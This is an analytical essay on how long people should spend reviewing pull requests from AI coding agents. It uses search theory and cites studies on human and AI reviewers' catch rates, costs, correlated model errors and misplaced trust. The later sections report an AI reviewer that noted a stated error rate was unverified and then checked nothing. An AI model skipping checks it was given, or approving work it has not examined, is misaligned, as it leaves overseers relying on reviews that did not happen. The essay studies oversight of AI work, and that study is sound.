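Automated scanners can flag possible faults before anyone notices them. Xia and Miller found that agent commits introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code than human commits did. For severe warnings, the difference was 51%. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects that adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't. After adoption, warnings from code-checking tools rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. In projects that already used AI in their code editors, the rise in complexity was statistically significant, but the rise in warnings was not. Many warnings are harmless, and scanners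 mostly miss well-formed code that does the wrong thing. Greater complexity may make later defects harder to find, but it isn't itself a defect.

### What reviewers catch

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know how many defects the code contained. Most such measurements predate coding agents. The 2004 edition of Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* gives a typical catch rate of 25% for informal code reviews (range 20% to 35%). For formal inspections, in which several people prepare separately and then go through the code together, the typical rate is 60% (range 45% to 70%). An ordinary PR review is closer to an informal review.

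How fast reviewers read affects how many defects they find. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose programmers had logged their time and defects. People who reviewed code at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects. They were checking their own work, and a reviewer who has never seen the code may need longer.

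Jason Cohen, whose company sold code review software, describes 2,500 reviews at Cisco in his 2006 book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they read faster than about 450 lines an hour or when the change was longer than a few hundred lines. But nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. Developers may put risky work into small changes, and reviewers may read it slowly, in which case the lower rates wouldn't mean that reviewers missed more.

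At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 18 minutes for the 61-line median PR at the company He and colleagues studied. The median Claude Code PR in Popescu and colleagues' sample changed 376 lines and would take almost two hours. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on it reads about 2,250 lines an hour, five times the speed at which the Cisco reviewers found fewer defects.

Some defects are hard to see no matter how slowly a reviewer reads. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, published in 2021, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 people to review code that didn't check its input properly, a common security flaw. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Sixty of the 146 didn't find the flaw even after the researchers warned them about it.

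Experiments on AI-written code are rarer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to review ChatGPT code to which other people had added bugs. The contractors found fewer bugs than AI reviewers did. In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, from the same year, Ningzhi Tang and colleagues had 28 people check and repair code from Copilot. Those who knew that an AI had written the code searched harder and did better, but had a higher mental workload. Both experiments used models that are several generations old, and neither measured a catch rate for a full-sized PR from a current agent.

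The field studies don't give a reliable catch rate for human reviewers. Watanabe and colleagues found that 21% of the merged PRs in their sample received bug fixes before the merge, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of the merged PRs in theirs were repaired afterwards. If those were all the defects, people would be catching more than 80% of them before the merge. But this estimate leaves out defects that nobody found within 30 days, counts bugs found by authors and tests as caught by reviewers, and combines two different samples.

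Weak evidence suggests that reviewing agents' code helps. Xia and Miller found that projects that merged more PRs without review also modified agent code more, relative to human code. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed PRs was associated with a difference of about 6%. The result is barely statistically significant, and projects that review less may differ in other ways.

Finding defects is also a smaller part of review than many people expect. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied reviews at Microsoft for their 2013 paper *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Developers and managers said the main purpose of review was to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 comments the researchers classified were about defects, and most of those defects were minor. About twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making code easier to read. Reviews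 also spread knowledge through the team and led to better solutions.

### Why catch rates may fall as agents improve

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists were also more likely to miss cancers when cancer was rare. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases had cancer, and 30% when the same cases were mixed into their normal screening work.

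If the effect carried over to code, fewer defects would still get past reviewers as agents improved. If 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures contained 10 tools instead of 100, searchers would miss 3 instead of 16, but they would also find only 7 instead of 84. The size of the effect in code review is unknown. Reviewers spend minutes on a change and have to follow its logic, and even in code without defects they find other things to comment on, which may keep them alert.

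People also check a system less carefully when it usually works. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. They caught about 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. There is related evidence for code, though not from people reviewing agents' PRs. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, by Neil Perry and colleagues, found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In a 2024 experiment by Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, reviewers who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the places it mentioned, and they didn't find a larger number of serious problems than reviewers who worked alone.

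The third reason is loss of skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, from 2026, describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. This shows that people can learn less when they code with AI, but the trial didn't test whether experienced reviewers get worse. The evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may explain the drop.

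Defects may also get harder to find. If better agents and tests remove the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be subtler, and human reviewers could catch a smaller share of them even with the same skill and attention.

### Plausible ranges

For the agents of 2025, the pre-merge evidence suggests an error rate between 13% and 28%. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, maintainers rejected 13% of PRs for a clear failure. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample of 567 PRs, the 102 with bug fixes and the 58 rejected without explanation together make up 28%. Both figures leave out defects that reviewers missed, but include some that ordinary tests would have caught. Today's models probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, though people also give them harder ones. For changes that have already passed their tests, a range of 5% to 30% seems plausible, with the running example's 10% in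 the lower half. This range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. The rate could be lower for simple documentation changes and higher for work on an old, poorly tested system.

It seems plausible that a reviewer who reads the change catches 20% to 60% of its defects. The running example uses a catch rate of about half for a ten-minute review, which is optimistic unless the change is small. The rate could be close to zero if the change is very large or the reviewer approves it without reading it. The 20% to 60% range is even less certain than the range for q, because most of the evidence comes from human-written code and from before 2010.

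Together, the two ranges are too wide to tell whether a ten-minute review is worthwhile. With the example's figures, each defect caught saves 570 minutes. At the low end of both ranges, the review saves about 6 minutes per change, less than the ten minutes it takes. At the high end of both, it saves over 100 minutes.

A team can narrow the range for reviewers' catch rate by planting known faults in some changes it sends for review, then removing any that reviewers miss before merging the changes. If reviewers found 20 of 50 planted faults, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The planted faults would have to resemble the agents' real mistakes, which is hard to ensure when nobody has found the mistakes that matter most.

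## How long to review each change

To find the best review time from the cost formula, the team needs to know F(v), the share of defects that reviewers find in v minutes. Field studies give rough estimates of catch rates, but don't show how the rate grows with review time. Search theory, which the US Navy developed to hunt submarines, provides a simple curve for F(v), from which the lowest-cost review time is easy to derive.

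### From submarine hunts to code review

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the navy's antisubmarine research group during the Second World War. Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the sunken submarine Scorpion in 1968. The US Coast Guard uses it to plan rescues at sea.

Koopman set out the basic model in a 1946 report. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives it by dividing a searcher's path into many short pieces, each with the same small chance of passing close enough to reveal the target. The searcher has no fixed plan and may cross ground already covered, so the chance on one piece doesn't depend on the others. The search fails only if every piece misses, so the chance of failure is the product of the chances of a miss on each piece, and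 it falls exponentially as the path gets longer. Engler considers the assumption of random search conservative but realistic, because navigation errors make even a systematic search partly random.

For a reviewer, moments of attention take the place of pieces of path. If finding a defect that is present takes m minutes on average, the share of defects found within v minutes is

F(v) = 1 − exp(−v/m)

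Here exp(−v/m) is the share of defects that reviewers still haven't found. In the example, m is 15 minutes, so that share halves with every 10.4 minutes of reading. Reviewers find 49% of the defects in ten minutes, 74% in twenty and 98% in an hour.

### The cheapest review time

Putting this curve into the cost formula gives

C(v) = v + q × R + q × (L − R) × exp(−v/m)

The first term is reading time. The second is the time repairs would take if reviewers found every defect, and the third is the extra time taken up by defects that escape. One more minute of reading adds a minute to the first term and subtracts q × (L − R)/m × exp(−v/m) minutes from the third.

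In the example, the first minute of reading saves 10% × 570/15, or 3.8 minutes. After ten minutes, another minute saves about 2. After twenty it saves 1, exactly what it costs, and the team should stop. Setting the saving equal to 1 and solving for v gives the general rule:

v = m × ln(q/q*), where q* = m/(L − R)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm and q* is the break-even error rate. If the error rate q is at or below q*, even the first minute of reading has no net benefit, so the best review time is zero. For the example team, q* is 15/570, or 2.63%. The team's error rate of 10% is 3.8 times as high, so its best review time is 15 × ln(3.8), or 20 minutes.

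| Review time per change | Share of defects found | Escaped defects per 1,000 changes | Total cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 28% | 72 | 49 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 49% | 51 | 42 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 74% | 26 | 38 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 14 | 41 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 98% | 2 | 64 minutes |

The best policy lets 26 of the 100 defects through, because finding more would take more reading time than it would save in damage. The policy requires about 330 hours of reading a month, roughly two people's full-time work, and still leaves the team about 370 hours better off than no review. The team doesn't have to hit twenty minutes exactly, since any review time between 15 and 25 minutes adds less than one minute per change to the total time spent on reading and damage.

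Near the break-even error rate, it hardly matters whether a change is reviewed. At an error rate of 3%, the best review time is about 2 minutes, which saves only 8 seconds per change compared with no review. At 2%, the best review time is zero.

Koopman worked on the harder problem of dividing a limited amount of searching among many places. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) reworks material from the 1946 report, which was still confidential. In his solution, places that are unlikely to hold the target get no search. The zero in the review rule comes from this result, and the full solution also bears on how to split review time between risky and safe changes.

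Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, added a running cost and the option to give up, which brings the problem closer to code review. In Iida's model the target always exists, whereas most code changes contain no defect. Each minute a reviewer spends without finding a defect therefore makes it more likely that the change has none.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), by an independent researcher, applies the one-place case of Koopman's solution to a person checking an AI's draft. Its κ, c and q† are the m, L and q* of the running example.

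The value of m in the rule should fit the size of the change. A change six times as long might take 90 minutes of reading per defect found instead of 15, which would raise q* to 15.8%. If longer changes were no more likely to contain a defect, the team should stop reading them. More plausibly, they contain about six times as many defects, and the best review takes six times as long, or two hours.

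### Better agents and easier checks

At the best review time, reviewers miss a share q*/q of the defects. Multiplying by q gives the share of all changes that have an escaped defect:

q × (q*/q) = q*

Because the agent's error rate cancels out, a better agent saves reviewers' time but doesn't reduce the number of escaped defects, as long as q stays above q*. When defects are rarer, each minute of reading finds fewer of them, so the best time to stop comes sooner and reviewers miss a larger share of them.

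| Error rate q | Mean search time m | Best review time | Escaped defects per 1,000 changes | Total cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 26 | 38 minutes |
| 5% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 26 | 26 minutes |
| 3% | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 26 | 18 minutes |
| 2% | 15 minutes | none | 20 | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 13 | 26 minutes |

Halving the search time, m, cuts the total cost by about as much as halving the error rate, and it also halves the number of escaped defects. A team could try to reduce m by asking agents for smaller changes, for tests that exercise the changed behaviour, or for a note of the riskiest decisions. Easier checking can justify longer reviews. At an error rate of 3%, halving m raises the best review time from 2 minutes to 6, because the extra reading is now worth the reviewer's time.

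Lijo predicts the constant escape rate and the advantage of easier checking, but nobody has tested either prediction. The rate is constant only per change, so if the number of PRs triples, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, even ideal review will let through three times as many defects unless q* falls.

The escape rate falls when each escaped defect takes up more time. If an escaped defect takes up 6,000 minutes, the break-even rate for the team whose agents err in 1% of changes drops to 0.25%, and the best review time is 21 minutes, almost the same as in the original example.

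Review time also limits how much any agent can speed up the work. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review an AI's version, which GPT-5 produces in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews everything, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

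### The cost of misplaced trust

Reviewers choose how long to read from what they believe about the agent, and they may be wrong. Suppose they think the error rate is t times lower than it is, but still high enough to justify some checking. By the rule, they read for m × ln(t) minutes less than they should. They also let through t times as many defects, so the share of changes with an escaped defect rises from q* to t × q*. Each extra escape costs L − R, and q* × (L − R) equals m, so the extra damage comes to m × (t − 1) minutes per change. Subtracting the reading time saved gives the loss:

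loss per change = m × (t − 1 − ln t)

If the example team believes its error rate is 5% when it is really 10%, t is 2. Its reviewers read for 10 minutes instead of 20, and the team loses 4.6 minutes per change. If it instead believes the rate is 20%, t is one half. Its reviewers read for 30 minutes, and the team loses 2.9 minutes per change. If its estimate is off by a factor of three, the team loses 13.5 minutes per change when it trusts the agent too much and 6.5 when it trusts the agent too little.

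Over-trust does more harm than under-trust because the damage grows in proportion to t, while the time saved grows only with the logarithm of t. Under-trust adds reading time that also grows only with the logarithm, and the extra reading lets fewer defects escape. For a tenfold mistake, Lijo puts the loss at 6.7 × m for over-trust, provided the reviewer still checks, and 1.4 × m for under-trust. Small mistakes in either direction do little harm. Underestimating the error rate by a sixth loses the example team about 16 seconds per change.

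The formula stops applying once reviewers believe that q is below q*, because they then check nothing and can't check any less. A team that mistakenly believes its error rate is 1% loses 60 minutes per change instead of 38. This mistake is hard to notice from time records because the team spends 22 minutes less on reading and repairs, while the 44 minutes of extra damage come later and often take up someone else's time.

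A reviewer who judges the agent correctly may still read too little, because other people bear the consequences of escaped defects. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accounts for this by modelling the worker's interests separately from the institution's. If the example's reviewers bore only a tenth of the loss from each escaped defect, or 60 minutes, their own break-even error rate would be 50%. They would then have no reason to read anything, although the team as a whole needs them to read for 20 minutes.

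Results from experiments with people are consistent with over-trust but don't isolate it as the cause. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They may have trusted the model too much or, as Lijo points out, they may have judged it correctly but checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had little consequence for them.

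### How reviewers respond to a stated error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers in 540 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, reviewed AI-drafted briefs that each gave nine figures from companies' financial filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts and told the reviewer how often the drafts were wrong. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that got through as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

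When Lijo stated the true error rate, the average number of lookups rose with it, as the model predicts. But in 96% of individual reviews, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything, rather than increasing lookups gradually as the rule does. At a stated rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, about half covered every line, and from 10% upwards all did.

Partial checks would have done slightly better near the switching point, because a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors. Three lookups caught 48% and nine caught all of them. This curve flattens as the exponential one does, but it reaches 100%. Because no error escaped a full check, the experiment couldn't test whether the escape rate stays constant as drafts improve.

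Lijo also told the reviewing model that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and errors remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it had the correct rate. By the time estimates in its instructions, trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage. Whenever an error remained, the reviewer had not looked at any line that exposed it. Adding a warning that the stated rate was unverified barely helped, and in 26 of 40 reviews the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

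The experiment tested one AI model whose instructions spelled out the costs, so it provides no direct evidence about people. Its planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The results are more relevant to teams that use AI reviewers, since a reassuring sentence in the instructions could make them skip the review.

Studies of radiologists provide some evidence on how stated error rates affect human review time. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, reanalysed two experiments, each with 22 experienced radiologists reading chest X-rays. The experimenters told them that 30%, 50% or 73% of the images were abnormal, but the true figure was always 50%. When told 30%, the radiologists spent an average of 10.3 seconds on each normal image in one experiment and 8.5 seconds in the other. When told 73%, they spent 17.1 and 18.3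 seconds.

Fanshawe shows that these times fit readers who stop once the chance of a remaining abnormality falls to just under 20%, so people seem to adjust their effort in the direction the rule requires. But the study reports averages, which can hide how individuals behave. Lijo's averages also rose steadily, even though most individual reviews were all or nothing. Looking at an X-ray for a few seconds is also very different from following the logic of a code change.

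### When the assumptions fail

The rule still holds when a change can have several defects, if each takes m minutes to find on average and costs L when it escapes. In that case, q is the average number of defects per change, and the reviewer must keep reading after finding the first one. Finding one may even be a reason to read for longer, since a careless change often has others.

If a change never has more than one defect, the reviewer can stop as soon as they find one. Otherwise, the best plan is to read until the chance that an undiscovered defect remains falls to q*. In the example, the reviewer reads for up to 21 minutes instead of 20, and 24 defects escape instead of 26. Lijo notes that under this plan, better agents would lead to slightly more escaped defects, because reviewers would stop a little sooner.

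The exponential curve is a larger assumption. De Guenin (1961), who extended Koopman's theory to other curves in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, pointed out that it is fairly realistic for many military searches but less suitable for others. Reviewers may also search unevenly. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change, so a defect in the last file may take much longer to find than one in the first.

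The table shows what three other departures from the exponential curve would do to the example.

| Assumption about reviewers | Best review time | Escaped defects per 1,000 changes | Total cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 20 minutes | 26 | 38 minutes |
| They need 10 minutes to understand a change before they can find anything | 30 minutes | 26 | 48 minutes |
| Half the defects take 5 minutes to find on average, the other half 25 | 14 minutes | 32 | 35 minutes |
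| They can never see 40% of the defects | 12 minutes | 66 | 53 minutes |

The ten-minute start is probably the most realistic of these for code. With it, the very short reviews that the basic rule recommends at low error rates are never the best choice. Below an error rate of about 6.9%, the team should read nothing, and just above it the best review takes about 25 minutes. If reviewers work this way, choosing between a full review and none is sensible.

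In the basic model, halving the agent's error rate to 5% doesn't change the number of escaped defects. With the table's mixture of easy and hard defects, the same improvement reduces them from 32 to 23 per 1,000 changes. Lijo also found that the escape rate didn't stay constant when he replaced the exponential curve with two others. But he proved that, whatever the curve, a reviewer following the best policy never checks more after lowering their estimate of the error rate, so over-trust can never reduce the number of escapes.

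The search time m may change as agents improve. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The shift toward answering "no" was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right. Code reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. Less precise studies also reported larger shifts, which suggests that publication bias may exaggerate the average.

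If the effect carries over to code, or if better agents leave mainly subtle mistakes, improving the agent could increase the number of escaped defects. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the search time doubles to 30 minutes. The break-even rate rises to 5.3%, so the team should stop reviewing. Escaped defects then rise from 26 to 50 per 1,000 changes, although the total time spent on review and escaped defects falls from 38 minutes per change to 30.

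The basic model also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who rejected every change would catch every defect, so *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) fixes the false-alarm rate in its model of checking. A simpler method is to add the time wasted on false alarms to the time spent reading. If reviewers raise one false alarm for every 100 minutes they read, and each wastes half an hour, then a minute of review takes up 1.3 minutes in total, and the best review time in the example drops from 20 minutes to 16. The same adjustment works when reviewers' time is scarce because other changes are waiting.

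### Choosing a time without knowing the inputs

A team rarely knows its error rate, q. For any fixed review time, the expected loss rises linearly with q, so an unsure team only needs its average estimate. Suppose it thinks that 5% and 30% are equally likely, the two ends of the plausible range for changes that have passed their tests. It should act as if the rate were 17.5% and read each change for 28 minutes. If it knew the rate, it would read for 10 minutes at 5% and 37 minutes at 30%. By not knowing, it loses an average of 5.4 minutes per change, or 89 hours a month. The team could profitably spend up to that much time each month finding out the rate, for instance by auditing a sample of changes.

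The escape cost L is harder still to measure, but Lijo suggests working out how high it would have to be for review to be worthwhile. In the example, a 20-minute review takes 22 minutes per change including repairs and prevents about 74 escapes per 1,000 changes, so it is worthwhile if L averages more than about 300 minutes per escaped defect. A team can often judge whether its average is above or below five hours, even if it can't tell whether it is ten hours or forty.

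## Automated reviewers and what they leave for people

How long a person should spend reviewing a change depends on the error rate of the changes that reach them. A team can therefore shorten human review by letting software catch some defects first. Tests and security scanners already do this, and an AI reviewer can also look for well-formed code that does the wrong thing.

### How an AI reviewer works

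An automated reviewer is a language model that usually starts when an agent opens a pull request. It receives the pull request's description, the diff and a copy of the repository. It can open other files and search for code that depends on the changed lines, and some reviewers can also run the code. After the fix to the invoice date, for example, a reviewer might find a second function that still uses the old rule.

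Some teams split code review among several agents. For *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues built a pipeline with four reviewers, one each for security, performance, design and logic. Each comment gives the file, line, problem and severity, and a fifth agent edits the code to resolve it. No reviewer checks whether a change matches its description, because the fifth agent couldn't act on such a comment unless someone specified the missing behaviour.

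The team can treat the comments as advisory, or ask for a pass-or-fail verdict and use it as a gate. A gate also needs a fallback for reviews that crash or return no usable verdict.

### The arithmetic of a first filter

If an AI reviewer catches a share c of the defects and someone repairs them, the error rate in the work that reaches people falls from q to q × (1 − c). In the running example, an AI reviewer that catches 60% of defects lowers the rate from 10% to 4%. Under the review-time rule, the best length for the human review then falls from 20 minutes to 6.

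The 6-minute figure is right only if the remaining defects are as easy to find as the original ones. An AI reviewer probably removes the easy ones first. If the rest take twice as long to find, m is 30 minutes and the break-even error rate q* rises to 5.3%. That is above 4%, so human review of routine changes is no longer worthwhile.

| Arrangement | Error rate reaching people | Best human review | Escaped defects per 1,000 changes | Total cost per change |
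|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 10% | 20 minutes | 26 | 38 minutes |
| AI reviewer, remaining defects equally hard to find | 4% | 6 minutes | 26 | 24 minutes |
| AI reviewer, remaining defects twice as hard to find | 4% | none | 40 | 26 minutes |

The totals include half an hour to repair each defect the AI reviewer catches, but not the reviewer's fee or its false alarms. With harder defects, the policy with the lowest total lets through 14 more defects per 1,000 changes than human review alone did.

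Even when the remaining defects are no harder to find, the 6-minute human review saves only 1.5 minutes per change over the AI reviewer alone. If people need ten minutes to understand a change before they can find any defects, they should already stop reading at 4%.

More generally, human review is worthwhile only while the catch rate c is below 1 − q*/q. In the example, that limit is 74% if the remaining defects are equally hard to find, and 47% if they are twice as hard.

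### What AI reviewers catch

Some measured catch rates are above these limits and others are below them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had caught half of the bugs in review and found the other half only after the merge. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original PRs and checked whether their top five comments identified the known bug.

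The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

These results also suggest roughly how hard the remaining bugs are for people to find. The AI reviewer missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of the bugs that people had missed. People had therefore caught about 36% of the bugs it missed, compared with 50% of the whole set. On the exponential search curve, this means the remaining bugs take about 1.5 times as long to find. In the example, m would rise to 23 minutes and q* to 4.0%, the same as the error rate that reaches people, so human review would just about break even. The estimate is fragile because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody ever found and, by design, includes equal numbers of bugs that people caught and missed.

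The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes. People were better than the AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs.

Other benchmarks give lower rates. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 584 known defects back to the PRs that introduced them. The strongest AI reviewers detected about a third, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The benchmarks use different defects and review tools, so a team can't assume that any one catch rate applies to its own code.

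### Patches that look right but are wrong

Tests usually run before review, so a review gate mainly has to catch defects that the tests missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang tested AI reviewers on such cases in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026). They used 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. According to stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct.

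Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks and checks before it answers. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
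| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, at $0.41 for each extra catch. At high effort it caught only one more than at medium, for $2.30. The smaller models gained more from high effort, and Haiku at high effort came fairly close to Opus at medium for 8% of the price. The study had too few patches to show whether the two are equally good. Only the Opus part was preregistered, meaning the researchers had publicly fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

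The false approvals may be less serious than they look. An AI model compared the failing tests with the original bug reports and judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the report didn't require what the test checked. Without those 32, Opus at medium effort accepted 9 of 23 wrong patches, or 39%. Across all settings, the reviewer described the defect in its comments in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, so a team that uses only the verdict would miss those warnings.

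If Opus at medium effort performed equally well for the example team, it would leave an error rate of 4.7%, and the best human review would take about 9 minutes. It would also block about 51 correct changes a month. If each false alarm wasted half an hour, the team would lose 26 hours but still save about 160 hours overall, for less than $100 in fees. This again assumes that the remaining defects are no harder to find.

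False alarms can do more harm when another agent acts on them without a person checking, because each unnecessary edit could introduce a new defect. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents responded to GitHub Copilot's comments on five PRs that contained no defects. The study tested two models, and each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

### What an AI review costs

Prices vary far more than catch rates do. The Opus 5 reviews in CRBugBench each cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes. According to freeCodeCamp, Anthropic's Code Review product averages $15 to $25 per review, while CodeRabbit charges $24 to $30 per developer per month for its Pro plan.

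In the example, the AI reviewer that catches 60% of defects saves almost 14 minutes per change. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, the team could pay up to $23 per review, not counting time spent on false alarms. A $3 review would clearly be worthwhile, but a $20 one would leave little margin.

In October 2026, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues reported running their five-agent pipeline on 465 agent-written PRs with three models. They measured cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Review used about 85% of the tokens in a typical run, and fixes used the rest.

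Diff size had the largest effect on token cost. The estimates imply that doubling the number of changed lines raises the cost by 25% to 51%, depending on the model, so splitting a PR in half would raise the total cost by roughly 33% to 60%. The split may still be worth it, since AI reviewers in CRBugBench found fewer bugs in large changes.

For PRs of the same size, the agents also used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point on CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10. They took more turns on low-scoring code but didn't write more comments. Low-scoring files also tended to be long, and the researchers could no longer detect the effect after allowing for file length. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which sells the score. The study didn't check whether the comments were correct, so we can't tell from it which reviews were worth their cost.

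### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

Suppose the customer who complained about late-evening invoices meant local time, but the agent assumes the server's time zone and writes both the fix and its tests on that assumption. A second copy of the same model may read the complaint the same way and approve the change. A team needs to know how often the reviewer catches mistakes made by its coding agent, and that rate could be lower than the rate for bugs in general. Many of CRBugBench's bugs predate coding agents.

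*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) collects evidence that when several models voted on solutions to a programming problem, they tended to agree on the same plausible but wrong answers. It also reports that tests written by AI reflected the errors typical of the model that wrote them.

A second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers missed defects independently. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have rejected about 42. They rejected 34, because both rejected the same 22. Haiku caught only 5 of the 26 that Opus missed, or 19%.

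For the example team, that gap could determine whether people read code at all. Two independent reviewers that each catch 60% of defects would leave an error rate of 1.6%, well below the original q* of 2.6%. If the second catches only 19% of what the first misses, the rate is 3.2%, and a short human review is still worthwhile.

Using a model from another company might reduce the overlap. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors between them. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song also cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350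 models and found that larger and more accurate models made more similar errors.

Some security flaws escaped all eight models tested in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The models reviewed the original changes that had introduced 265 flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. Four of the models found about three-quarters each. If their misses had been independent, those four together would have missed only about one flaw, but all eight together missed 23. In 68% of misses, the model pointed to a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation, which could send a human reviewer after the wrong problem.

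Many teams let agents check their own work. Kerner (2026), writing in VentureBeat, describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. At least some of these organisations also use human review, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. In addition, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags.

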